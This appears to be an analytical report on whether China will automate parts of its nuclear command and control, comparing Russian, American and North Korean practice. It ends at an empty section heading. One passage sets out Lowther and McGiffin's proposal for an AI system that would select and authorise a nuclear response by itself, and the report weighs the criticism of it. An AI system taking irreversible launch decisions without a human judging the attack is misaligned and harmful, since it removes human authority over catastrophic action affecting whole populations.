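# Whether China will bring autonomy into its nuclear command and control

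## What nuclear command and control does, and what it would mean to automate it

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the set of people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Many writers add communications to the name and call it NC3. Every nuclear-armed state has such a system, but they vary widely. The American one has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft and telephone lines, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. China's system is simpler. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), another primer from the institute, points out that China has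 no Cold War hardware to retrofit and can therefore bring in current technology quickly.

China's nuclear forces belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission. China is enlarging those forces and building the sensors it would need to fire on warning of an attack. Its leaders also say that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Whether China will nonetheless automate parts of its command system depends largely on which parts are in question.

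A nuclear command and control system has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always fire when the legitimate authority orders it and never fire otherwise. Saltini and colleagues sort the usual safeguards by which demand they serve. Delayed retaliation, a pledge not to strike first and the storage of warheads apart from their missiles serve the "never" demand. A fully automated launch system serves the "always" demand, as does launching on warning. Such automation makes retaliation more certain but reduces a state's protection against accidents.

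### From sensor to launch

The Pentagon divides nuclear command and control into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. These include a lot of peacetime upkeep, such as training and maintenance. It is easier to see where automation fits by following a single alarm from the sensor to the missile through five steps: detect, assess, decide, transmit the order and execute.

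*Detect.* Infrared satellites pick up a rocket's heat within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile. Software already does much of this. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes warning systems in which a program that follows fixed rules identifies a launch and its trajectory, then passes the result to human operators to validate.

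*Assess.* The staff must then work out whether the alarm is real, how many missiles are coming and where they will land. In American practice, they must confirm the alarm with a second, independent kind of sensor. The obvious job for a machine is fusion, merging many streams of data into one picture. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a program at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors, which operators previously had to read in separate systems.

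*Decide.* Whoever holds authority over the weapons hears the assessment, consults and chooses. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the president's briefing covers how likely nuclear weapons are to achieve the country's objectives, and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications. Software can lay out the options and the likely consequences of each, and American command centres have such tools for use when time is short.

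*Transmit the order.* The order has to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews in a form they can authenticate, possibly after an attack has cut some communication links. Once a human has decided, a machine can compose the coded message and might also find a working route through a damaged network.

In the *execute* stage, crews launch the weapons, which then travel to their targets. If a target changes at the last moment, a machine could recalculate the flight path and prepare the firing solution for an officer to approve.

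The machine does not decide whether to launch in any of these examples. Saltini and colleagues say the same about the American systems they describe, which process information, suggest options and carry out human decisions quickly.

### Autonomy and the human in the loop

Autonomy means that a machine carries out a task, including the choices within it, without a human approving each step. It does not require advanced artificial intelligence. A system that follows a rule such as "if the satellite and the radar both report a missile, send the alert" is autonomous if nobody has to approve the alert first. Machine-learning software, which derives patterns from data, can handle messier tasks, but even its designers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

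The literature is confused about AI's role in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. But a Federation of American Scientists workshop report (FAS 2025) records a shared view among participants that AI is already there, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The two sources probably mean different things by AI. Nuclear systems have used rule-based automation since the Cold War, but that technology is different from the large models of recent years.

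Autonomy also comes in degrees, and the same degree matters more in some uses than in others. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, proposes judging each use by both its autonomy and its impact. Her autonomy scale runs from a single automated task to a system that operates with no human intervention. Her impact scale puts choosing communication paths at the bottom, analysing sensor data in the middle, advising on courses of action in a crisis higher up, and autonomous retaliation at the top.

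The most important distinction for China is between decision support and automated launch. *Decision support* is software that sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options while a human decides. *Automated launch* is an arrangement in which a machine can order a launch or release nuclear weapons without a human judging the attack at hand. People still build such a system and switch it on, and they may have picked its targets years earlier. The Soviet Perimeter system, meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership died, came close to automated launch.

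*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) discusses an alternative proposed by the retired American admiral James Winnefeld. Machines might do much of the work, but a human would still judge the particular attack. The president would choose a response while the missiles were in flight. If the president then died, the forces would carry out that response only after confirming multiple nuclear explosions and waiting some hours.

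A decision has a *human in the loop* if a human must make or approve it. Specialists contrast this with a human *on* the loop, who can stop the machine but whose approval is not required, and a human *out of* the loop, who has no part in the decision.

The effect of a rule requiring human control depends on which decisions it covers. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (Arms Control Association, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*). That wording covers both the assessment before a decision and the launch after it, but doesn't specify which actions are critical. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on narrower wording that covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*).

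A state can keep the narrow promise and still automate the other four steps. Suppose software raises the alarm, classifies it as genuine, and draws up and ranks the options on the leader's screen. The leader picks one, and more software encodes the order, routes it and retargets the missiles. The state has kept its promise because a human made the decision. States have not agreed on anything stricter. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that they have yet to define which specific actions must remain under human oversight.

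Shanahan, a retired American general, thinks the neglected danger is that machines will influence what leaders believe is happening. He argues that automated launch authority is a well-understood risk and fairly easy to forbid, but that it is much harder to tell how far machines have shaped leaders' beliefs. Even an image-recognition program or a language model used in ordinary, non-nuclear intelligence work can affect an assessment that later reaches the people considering a nuclear strike, and they may not know that a machine contributed to it.

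Human review is supposed to catch such errors, but does so imperfectly. *Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says that it can lead a person who is formally in the loop to merely observe what the machine decides. Hruby and Miller also describe the opposite failing, the "trust gap", in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Some research suggests that this distrust comes early and that over time people start to follow the machine even against their own expert judgement. If so, operators would be least ready to doubt a warning system with a long clean record.

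Saltini saw both tendencies in tabletop exercises with experts from the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many players preferred traditional systems to AI, though younger players were more willing to trust it. Players in general trusted AI advice more when it matched what they already believed. The exercises were small and limited to invited participants, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how common it is.

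Participants at the FAS workshops worried more about outputs designed for rapid decisions than about outputs people would have time to check. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and Hruby and Miller estimate that a leader would have about 15 minutes to decide.

### Postures and warning errors

Not every state needs to decide in 15 minutes. One that plans on *riding out an attack* waits until the warheads have landed and retaliates with whatever survives. This works only if it has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Launch on warning* means firing in retaliation after sensors report an incoming attack and before it lands. (Some American officials prefer the term "launch under attack" when several independent sensors have confirmed the warning. Su and colleagues call that misleading, since the missiles would still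 leave before any warhead had gone off.)

The choice between the two postures depends partly on how well an enemy could carry out a *counterforce* attack, which is one aimed at a state's nuclear weapons and their command system. As sensors and software get better at finding mobile missile launchers, a state with a small arsenal has less reason to believe that enough of it would survive such an attack. Hruby and Miller warn that this fear could push such states towards launching on warning, the posture in which fast machines are most useful.

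*No first use* is China's declared policy since 1964 of never being the first to use nuclear weapons. On paper it is compatible with either posture, because a launch on warning counts as retaliation. But if China launched on warning, keeping the pledge would depend on its sensors, since a false warning could lead it to strike first without meaning to.

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a *false positive*) or miss one that is (a *false negative*). A state that plans to ride out an attack before retaliating can tolerate an occasional false positive, because it waits and no missiles arrive. It can also tolerate a false negative if its forces can survive the attack. If a state plans to launch on warning, a false positive may lead it to start a nuclear war, and a false negative may cause it to lose the missiles it planned to fire.

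Better software might reduce both errors, but for any given detector, a lower threshold for raising the alarm catches more real attacks and produces more false alarms. Designers have little data for setting that threshold. Missile tests show what a launch looks like, but Hruby and Miller note that there are few recorded failures of early-warning systems, so engineers would have to simulate them.

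### Four questions about China

"Will China automate its nuclear command?" is therefore too coarse a question. It contains at least four, and the answers may differ:

1. Will China automate warning and the handling of data?
2. Will it let machines advise its leaders on their options?
3. Will it automate launch itself?
4. Will it let nuclear delivery vehicles steer themselves?

A government that automates warning or advice will not necessarily automate launch. Hruby and Miller rate decision support as relatively low in risk and automated retaliation as the most dangerous use of AI in NC3, and a government could easily agree and act accordingly.

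Steering is a separate question because it concerns what happens after the launch order. A ballistic missile already flies without human contact, but people choose its target and course beforehand. A fully autonomous vehicle could change its route, dodge interceptors, identify a target, loiter or return. In 2021 Hruby and Miller found no nuclear weapon that met this description. A state could build one and still leave the order to launch it entirely to a human.

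The evidence on all four questions is indirect, because China publishes almost nothing about its command system. It has not disclosed how a warning travels from its sensors to its leaders, and Hruby and Miller looked for a stated Chinese intention on autonomy in nuclear weapons but found none. Saltini writes that much of what outsiders know comes from foreign analysts, hints in official documents and extrapolation from China's wider technological progress. Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" refers primarily to the software and applications of command-and-control systems, whereas the American term covers the whole infrastructure, so a Chinese text about automating NC3 may be about something more modest than an American reader would assume. Some of the four questions are also harder to study than others, because outsiders can photograph radar stations and missile silos but not software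 that ranks options.

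## What Russia and the United States have automated

Russia and the United States have both automated much of the work of detecting an attack and passing on an order. They differ most in how they prepared for an attack that kills the leadership. Blair (2014) attributes this difference to political culture. American presidents gave senior and mid-grade generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders were used to strict central control and would not delegate that authority, so they dug deep bunkers and built machinery to ensure retaliation.

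### How Perimeter works

Western writers usually apply the names Perimeter and Dead Hand to the whole Soviet arrangement for retaliating after the leaders are dead. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, distinguishes the two in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), using Dead Hand for the general procedure and Perimeter for one of several communication systems that serve it.

The procedure follows from a decision about posture. In the late 1960s Soviet planners considered launching on warning and rejected it, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Their radars gave too little notice, and they expected many of their missiles to survive an American attack. They chose to ride out the attack instead, which meant that a launch order had to get through after warheads had begun to land. The resulting sequence has six steps:

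1. *Alarm.* Satellites and radars report an attack. The warning system grades it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. *Activation.* The duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call with the political and military leaders. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals, the so-called nuclear briefcases. In peacetime the equipment is physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, and this command makes it capable.
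3. *Waiting.* The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. Leaders who are still alive then decide whether to retaliate, and they may decline.
4. *The reserve post.* The preliminary command also authorises at least one protected reserve command post to act alone. It can issue a launch order if it detects nuclear explosions and has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central post.
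5. *Command rockets.* The order goes out through several channels. One of them is Perimeter, whose rockets carry radio transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast the order as they fly over the country.
6. *Launch.* Missiles that have survived in their silos receive the signal and fire without any action by their crews. Later versions also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

Only Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff have the nuclear briefcases. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the command posts need codes from at least two of the three. The preliminary command is still not a launch order, and Podvig thinks leaders could send it without overwhelming evidence.

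American intelligence watched a test of the later steps on 13 November 1984. Bruce Blair, the American analyst who first described the system publicly, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993), the General Staff sent an activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station ordered a communications rocket to launch from the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

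The conditions in the fourth step give some protection against a false alarm. A faulty satellite cannot set off a launch by itself, because a launch also requires the preliminary command, the explosions and the silence from Moscow. The protection is weaker in a crisis, when leaders may already have sent the preliminary command as a precaution. An accidental detonation combined with a communications failure might then be enough. RAND, an American research organisation, lists the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

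### Does anyone in the bunker still decide?

The main accounts agree that the missiles can fire without their local crews, but they disagree about the role of the people in the protected reserve post. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". His source was Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command. Yarynich later clarified that the people in the post made the final decision, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, a summary of recent findings by the exiled Russian opposition figure Khodorkovsky (2026). A 2009 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson gave a similar version. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary, authority passes to a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button.

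RAND describes an automated system that can launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. That wording leaves open whether an officer in a bunker would still be involved in the launch.

The best documentary evidence is an internal memorandum from 1985, published by the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department in charge of military industry, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that top commanders would activate in a crisis, notifying the adversary. By Khodorkovsky's dating, Perimeter was already in service, so Belyakov was presumably asking for something it did not yet do. Podvig concluded in 2006 that the Soviet Union never built the fully automatic system and that Perimeter was quite different.

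Podvig has since allowed for more automation. In 2025 he wrote that outsiders do not know how much freedom the crew of the reserve post would have, though the Soviet documents show that the system never ran in automatic mode. In 2026 he accepted that the rules permit automatic operation in principle and that the capability already existed in the 1980s. He was responding to Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped to modernise the reserve post after 2005. Khalin had written that it could now work "both in automated and in automatic mode". An officer makes the last decision in automated mode, whereas in automatic mode, once leaders have selected it, the sequence can run to the end without another human decision.

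Khalin was in a position to know, but he was describing his own project to fellow veterans, and the claim rests on a single phrase. Russia seems likely to have the technical means to remove the officer from the process, but nobody has produced evidence that its leaders have ever done so.

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an officer or a circuit acts at this point in the sequence. The officer would be deep inside a mountain, with orders to act when a red light comes on, and a circuit could respond to the same light. An incident in the mid-1970s is evidence that the difference does matter. A malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an automatic order to go on combat alert, and only one centre obeyed. Officers at the others recognised the mistake and ignored the order, which a circuit would not have done. But those officers were serving in peacetime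 and had good reason to suspect an error. A crew that had just registered nuclear explosions and lost contact with Moscow would have much less reason to hesitate.

The reserve post was in the news again in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on procurement records for Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) included Podvig's objection that Russia had never switched the system off. The evidence supports him. The commander of the rocket forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and a photographed poster of the bunker's history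 shows continuous operation. The building work is good evidence that Russia still fears losing its leadership in a first strike, but it doesn't show who or what would trigger a launch.

### Automatic warning

Podvig thinks people should worry more about the start of the launch sequence than the end. He points to the assessment of early-warning data, which both Russia and the United States have already automated, and to the preliminary command that follows from it in Russia.

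Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, lists maximum automation of warning messages among the principles behind the Russian system. Software sets and raises the threat level. The operator reports over a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and can urge superiors to block it as an error. The designers first planned a visual channel that would let operators look at the satellite picture, but later removed it. They argued that leading experts had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, while an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. Yet in the best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, the duty officer rejected the computer's report partly because there was no visual confirmation. Ryabikhin concedes that designers cannot foresee every natural event, provocation or human mistake and write it into the algorithm.

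Podvig thinks a "massive launch" alarm may also go to the General Staff automatically, with the lower command centres sending their evaluation afterwards. A false alarm in January 1978 shows the risk of this. The commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East wanted to demonstrate his equipment to a visiting party official, and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the first missile was projected to hit.

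Nobody began the retaliation procedure in 1978, both because the Soviet posture was to ride out an attack before retaliating and because Soviet officers knew their warning system was unreliable and were skeptical of its alarms.

How much this matters in Russia today depends on whether it still intends to wait rather than launch on warning. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use if it receives "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as an option that adds to an attacker's uncertainty, and he expects the underlying procedure to be largely unchanged. Blair held that the Soviet Union had already adopted launch on warning, after the United States did. If Blair was right, the output of an automated assessment feeds directly into a decision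 to fire.

### A computer model of American intentions

The Soviet Union also used a machine for the harder task of judging whether the United States was preparing to attack. The main public account, declassified in 2015, is a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Around 1979 the KGB began running a computer model that weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet officials considered 60 per cent reasonably safe and 40 per cent dangerous. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45 per cent.

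The weak point was the data. In an operation called RYaN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, KGB headquarters told its stations abroad to look for signs of preparation for war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters then treated the reports as confirmation of its original fear. The score would get worse even if the arithmetic was correct, because the people collecting the data were selecting it to fit the conclusion.

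The model only supported decisions and could not launch anything. It is also unclear how much it influenced the leadership. The historian Simon Miles has argued that the Soviet "war scare" of 1983 is largely a myth, and much of the evidence for it comes from defectors and Western intelligence. But the same failure could happen with modern computers, because any program that estimates an enemy's intentions needs people or other programs to choose what counts as a sign of them.

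### The Moscow control centre and Poseidon

Russia has also modernised the human side of the system. On 1 December 2014 it opened a national defence command centre in Moscow, replacing a General Staff headquarters that had served for fifty years. One of the centre's three branches manages the nuclear forces. Ryabikhin describes that branch as carrying out the decisions of the highest political and military leaders, so the centre is evidence of more central control, not of automated launch. He expected a new generation of command software, due after 2016, to send combat orders directly to missile launchers and give newer missiles their targets in flight, which would automate the transmission and execution of orders. He also repeats a report that Perimeter's central component uses artificial intelligence, but it should carry little weight because he calls it unconfirmed.

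Nuclear weapons that steer themselves are a separate issue. Russia's Poseidon is a very large, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Vladimir Putin unveiled it in 2018 and announced in October 2025 that Russia had launched one from a submarine and started its reactor. Radio signals penetrate seawater poorly, so a torpedo on a long, deep run must mostly navigate itself. Russia has not disclosed whether Poseidon can also evade defenders or choose among targets.

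Such a weapon is attractive because missile defences cannot stop it, which makes retaliation more certain. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that an uncrewed nuclear vehicle might get out of control or be hacked. As far as outsiders know, a human would still order the launch.

### What the United States has automated

American automation began in the 1950s, when the air force built SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar reports and helped direct interceptors against bombers. From the 1960s both superpowers worked on automating threat detection, logistical planning, message traffic and weapon guidance, according to an article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin on the website of Air University, the American air force's education centre. They add that American leaders were reluctant to automate higher-level assessments or the launch decision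 because the consequences of a failure were so serious.

The United States relied on officers to respond if its leaders were killed. Blair wrote that commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed that they were still in effect. These conditions are almost the same as those at the Soviet reserve post. If the crew in the Urals does decide whether to retaliate, the two systems are more alike than the name Dead Hand suggests, and the main difference is that Soviet machinery bypasses everyone below the crew.

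Modernisation is automating more warning and analysis. NORAD's Pathfinder program, which merges sensor data for human operators, is typical. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that operates American nuclear forces, said that artificial intelligence would help commanders handle growing amounts of data and decide faster, but that it must never make the decisions for them.

Since 2022, Congress has written part of the political commitment behind that statement into law. The Biden administration made its human-control pledge in a review of nuclear policy, which a later president can replace at will. The annual defence act for fiscal year 2025 then declared it American policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. This provision did not lapse when Donald Trump returned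 to office in January 2025. However, it is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, and it is narrower than the 2022 pledge, which also covered actions critical to *informing* a decision. The ban on machines executing a launch by themselves therefore has firmer legal backing than the promise about warning and advice, and it is unclear whether the present administration considers itself bound by the wider wording.

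The United States' general policy on military AI favours speed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to turn the military into an "AI-first" force, in which he judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of imperfect alignment. It set up seven priority projects, one of which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. The strategy covers the armed forces as a whole and does not give software the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It is more likely to affect nuclear command indirectly, through the kind of intelligence and planning tools that Shanahan warned about.

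### The argument for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, who have both taught nuclear strategy to the American military, made the best-known case for going further in a 2019 article. They start from what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. A submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes, half as long as a land-based one, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning. They argue that a president will eventually not have time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order, and that an enemy who knows this may be tempted to strike.

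They considered three other remedies:

- The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. This would be expensive and would mean accepting a great many American deaths.
- It could strike first on intelligence that an attack was coming, which they regarded as contrary to American values.
- It could station fast weapons near its opponents, so that both sides felt the same danger and negotiated. A single refusal, by China for example, would wreck that plan.

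Their fourth option was an AI-based system that would detect an attack, pick a response from a list the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that this would go beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) made the proposal more specific. A new president would work through many attack scenarios with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process the warning and show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that choice and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before data moved forward, and a human would step in if they did not. In a crisis,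 the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, a notification Belyakov had suggested in 1985. The announcement alone is meant to deter an attack, and researchers have since tested that idea in experiments.

Part of Lowther and McGiffin's argument is hard to dispute. Presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision for the first time with less than ten minutes to make it. Practising in peacetime would help, and the manual mode might too, but neither requires automated launch.

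The automatic mode has met more resistance. Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, said publicly in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hold back from using AI. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, took a more cautious approach to integration. They wanted to discuss the technical merits of particular uses, and objected both to vague calls for an automated response system and to dismissals of the whole idea as crazy. Horowitz and colleagues gave technical reasons for caution. Rule-based systems often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee. Opponents can fool machine-learning systems with deliberately misleading data, and in 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged those systems too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved enormously since then, but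 real data is still scarce. Lowther and McGiffin themselves noted that a program cannot learn nuclear war the way it can master Go, by playing it over and over.

Their safeguard of using several algorithms is also weaker than it looks. Suppose three programs each misclassify one event in a thousand. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about once in a billion events. But if all three use the same infrared data, an unusual reflection that causes an error in one may well cause errors in the others, and the rate at which all three are wrong together could be far closer to one in a thousand. Requiring confirmation from radar, as the United States does now, helps because radar fails for different reasons.

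In their comparison with Russia, Lowther and McGiffin also write that Perimeter treats a loss of contact with the leadership as a sign that the leaders are dead, and that this leads to a launch. They leave out nuclear explosions, which Podvig and Blair both list as a condition. Their own automatic mode would respond to inbound weapons, before anything had exploded, so an American system with that design would be easier to set off by mistake than Perimeter.

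The proposal would also address a danger that the United States can address in other ways. Horowitz and colleagues expect risky automation to appeal most to states that doubt their ability to retaliate. American missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, and a president who trusts them to survive has less need to respond within six minutes. The United States has not adopted the proposal, and Congress has written an opposing policy into law.

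### North Korea's rule on automatic retaliation

North Korea is the only state whose published law refers to an automatic nuclear strike. Its parliament passed the law, which sets nuclear forces policy, in September 2022. The official English text states that if an attack endangers the nuclear forces' command system, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The targets include the enemy's command.

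The rule on what happens when an attack threatens the commander is in the 2022 law, not the newer constitution, though some reports have linked it to the constitution. North Korea's parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026, and an official website published the full text that November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). The change most relevant here strengthened Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

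North Korea could carry out the law's "automatic" strike without a machine, by giving officers sealed orders to fire as soon as they lose contact with Pyongyang. That would be closer to American pre-delegation than to Perimeter. North Korea has good reason to leave the method vague, because it wants to persuade South Korea and the United States that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. The text is therefore very weak evidence that North Korea has an automated system, though it is solid evidence of a threat.

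### The record compared

Whether China would be isolated if it did not automate depends on what Russia and the United States have automated, and that differs by function.

| State | Function automated | Human role | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Early warning, including threat levels | Operators can dispute an alarm; leaders decide on the response | Fairly strong: Ryabikhin and Podvig agree on the outline |
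| Russia | Relay of the launch order by command rockets, and firing of surviving missiles | Someone must start the sequence; local crews are unnecessary | Strong: the 1984 test and several insider accounts |
| Russia | Launch order from the reserve post | Leaders must first activate the system; a crew then decides, unless leaders have chosen automatic mode | Moderate that the automatic mode exists; no evidence of its use |
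| Soviet Union | Scoring the likelihood of an American attack | KGB officers supplied the data and leaders read the results | Moderate: declassified American intelligence and defectors |
| Russia | Steering of the Poseidon torpedo | A human orders the launch, as far as outsiders know | Strong that the weapon exists; weak on how autonomous it is |
| United States | Warning, data fusion and message handling | Staff confirm the attack and the president decides | Strong: official descriptions |
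| United States | Automated launch | Not adopted; Lowther and McGiffin propose it | Strong that stated policy is against it |
| North Korea | Retaliation if an attack endangers the command system | Unknown: officers might carry out the advance plan | Strong for the legal text; very weak for any machinery |

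## What can be observed of China's nuclear forces and command system

Outsiders studying China's nuclear forces and command system have to work from satellite photographs, missile tests, foreign intelligence assessments and Chinese military textbooks. By contrast, Russian veterans have published a good deal about Perimeter, and American officials openly describe parts of their command system.

### The size of the force

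*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. China has never published a figure, so the estimate draws on commercial satellite images, parade footage, Chinese documents, American government statements and private conversations with officials. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts the 2019 total at about 290, so the arsenal has more than doubled in seven years. It is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed warheads, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation.

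Several publications say China has 620 warheads, but they largely repeat one estimate. The *Times* took it from the Federation of American Scientists, where Kristensen and Korda work. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, summarises the same research in its nuclear tables. Kristensen and colleagues get above 600 from the forces they observe only by assuming that up to 160 warheads are assigned to China's new silos, where it is still installing missiles.

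The silos are easy to count from space. Since 2020 China has built about 320 of them for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which can launch quickly, in three northern desert fields: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is much harder to tell how many contain missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense estimates in its latest yearly survey of China's forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), that more than 100 probably do. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial companies and saw no widespread loading, though they accept that they could have missed it. The department also says China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, so many silos are presumably empty.

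The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues consider this feasible, but they think the Pentagon extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, and growth has since slowed. China would have to add about 95 warheads a year, roughly twice its average since 2019, to go from 620 in late 2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030. It probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but would need to produce more for a much larger force. Earlier American forecasts are also a reason for caution. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the total in the low 200s. Since 2023 the Pentagon's reports have left out an earlier forecast of about 1,500 by 2035.

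China has six missile submarines with 12 launch tubes each, and one bomber unit with a known nuclear role. On 6 July 2026 a submarine fired a missile that came down in the Pacific more than 7,200 kilometres away. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2, which would make this the JL-2's first full-range test. China has been replacing the JL-2 with the JL-3, which has a range of about 10,000 kilometres. American officials have described China's submarine patrols as "near-continuous", but satellite images from 8 March 2026 show four of the submarines at their base and the other two at a shipyard, so none was on patrol that day.

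### Who can order a launch

The fullest public account of the command system is the political scientist Fiona Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019), which draws on textbooks for PLA officers, official histories and military newspapers. She concluded that the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top political leadership, must both authorise any alert or use of nuclear weapons.

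Other accounts emphasise Xi Jinping's personal authority. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, thought that in all likelihood only Xi could authorise a nuclear attack, as chairman of the commission and head of the party. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American air force think tank, also concluded that Xi has the ultimate authority. These accounts are compatible if the two bodies formally approve a decision that Xi has already made in practice. None of them explains who would decide if Xi were dead or unreachable.

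An order probably goes from the Central Military Commission to its joint operations centre in Beijing, then to Rocket Force headquarters, and on through missile bases, brigades and battalions to the launch companies. Unlike the army, navy and air force, nuclear missile units do not take their operational orders from regional commands. China described its system briefly in a report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in April 2026. It called its nuclear command "highly centralized" and the process "lean and efficient", and said the force raises its alert level only on the commission's order.

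Kristensen and colleagues summarise analyses that describe six stages of alert. The force starts at day-to-day readiness and moves through three levels of preparation. At the highest level, designated base commanders gain authority to launch, but only once they receive a formal order from the commission. A preparatory order then gives the units exact timings, and the formal order follows. Humans issue instructions at every stage, but the sequence describes a crisis that builds gradually. Going through all six stages after a missile is already in the air would be very hard.

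### What "command automation" means

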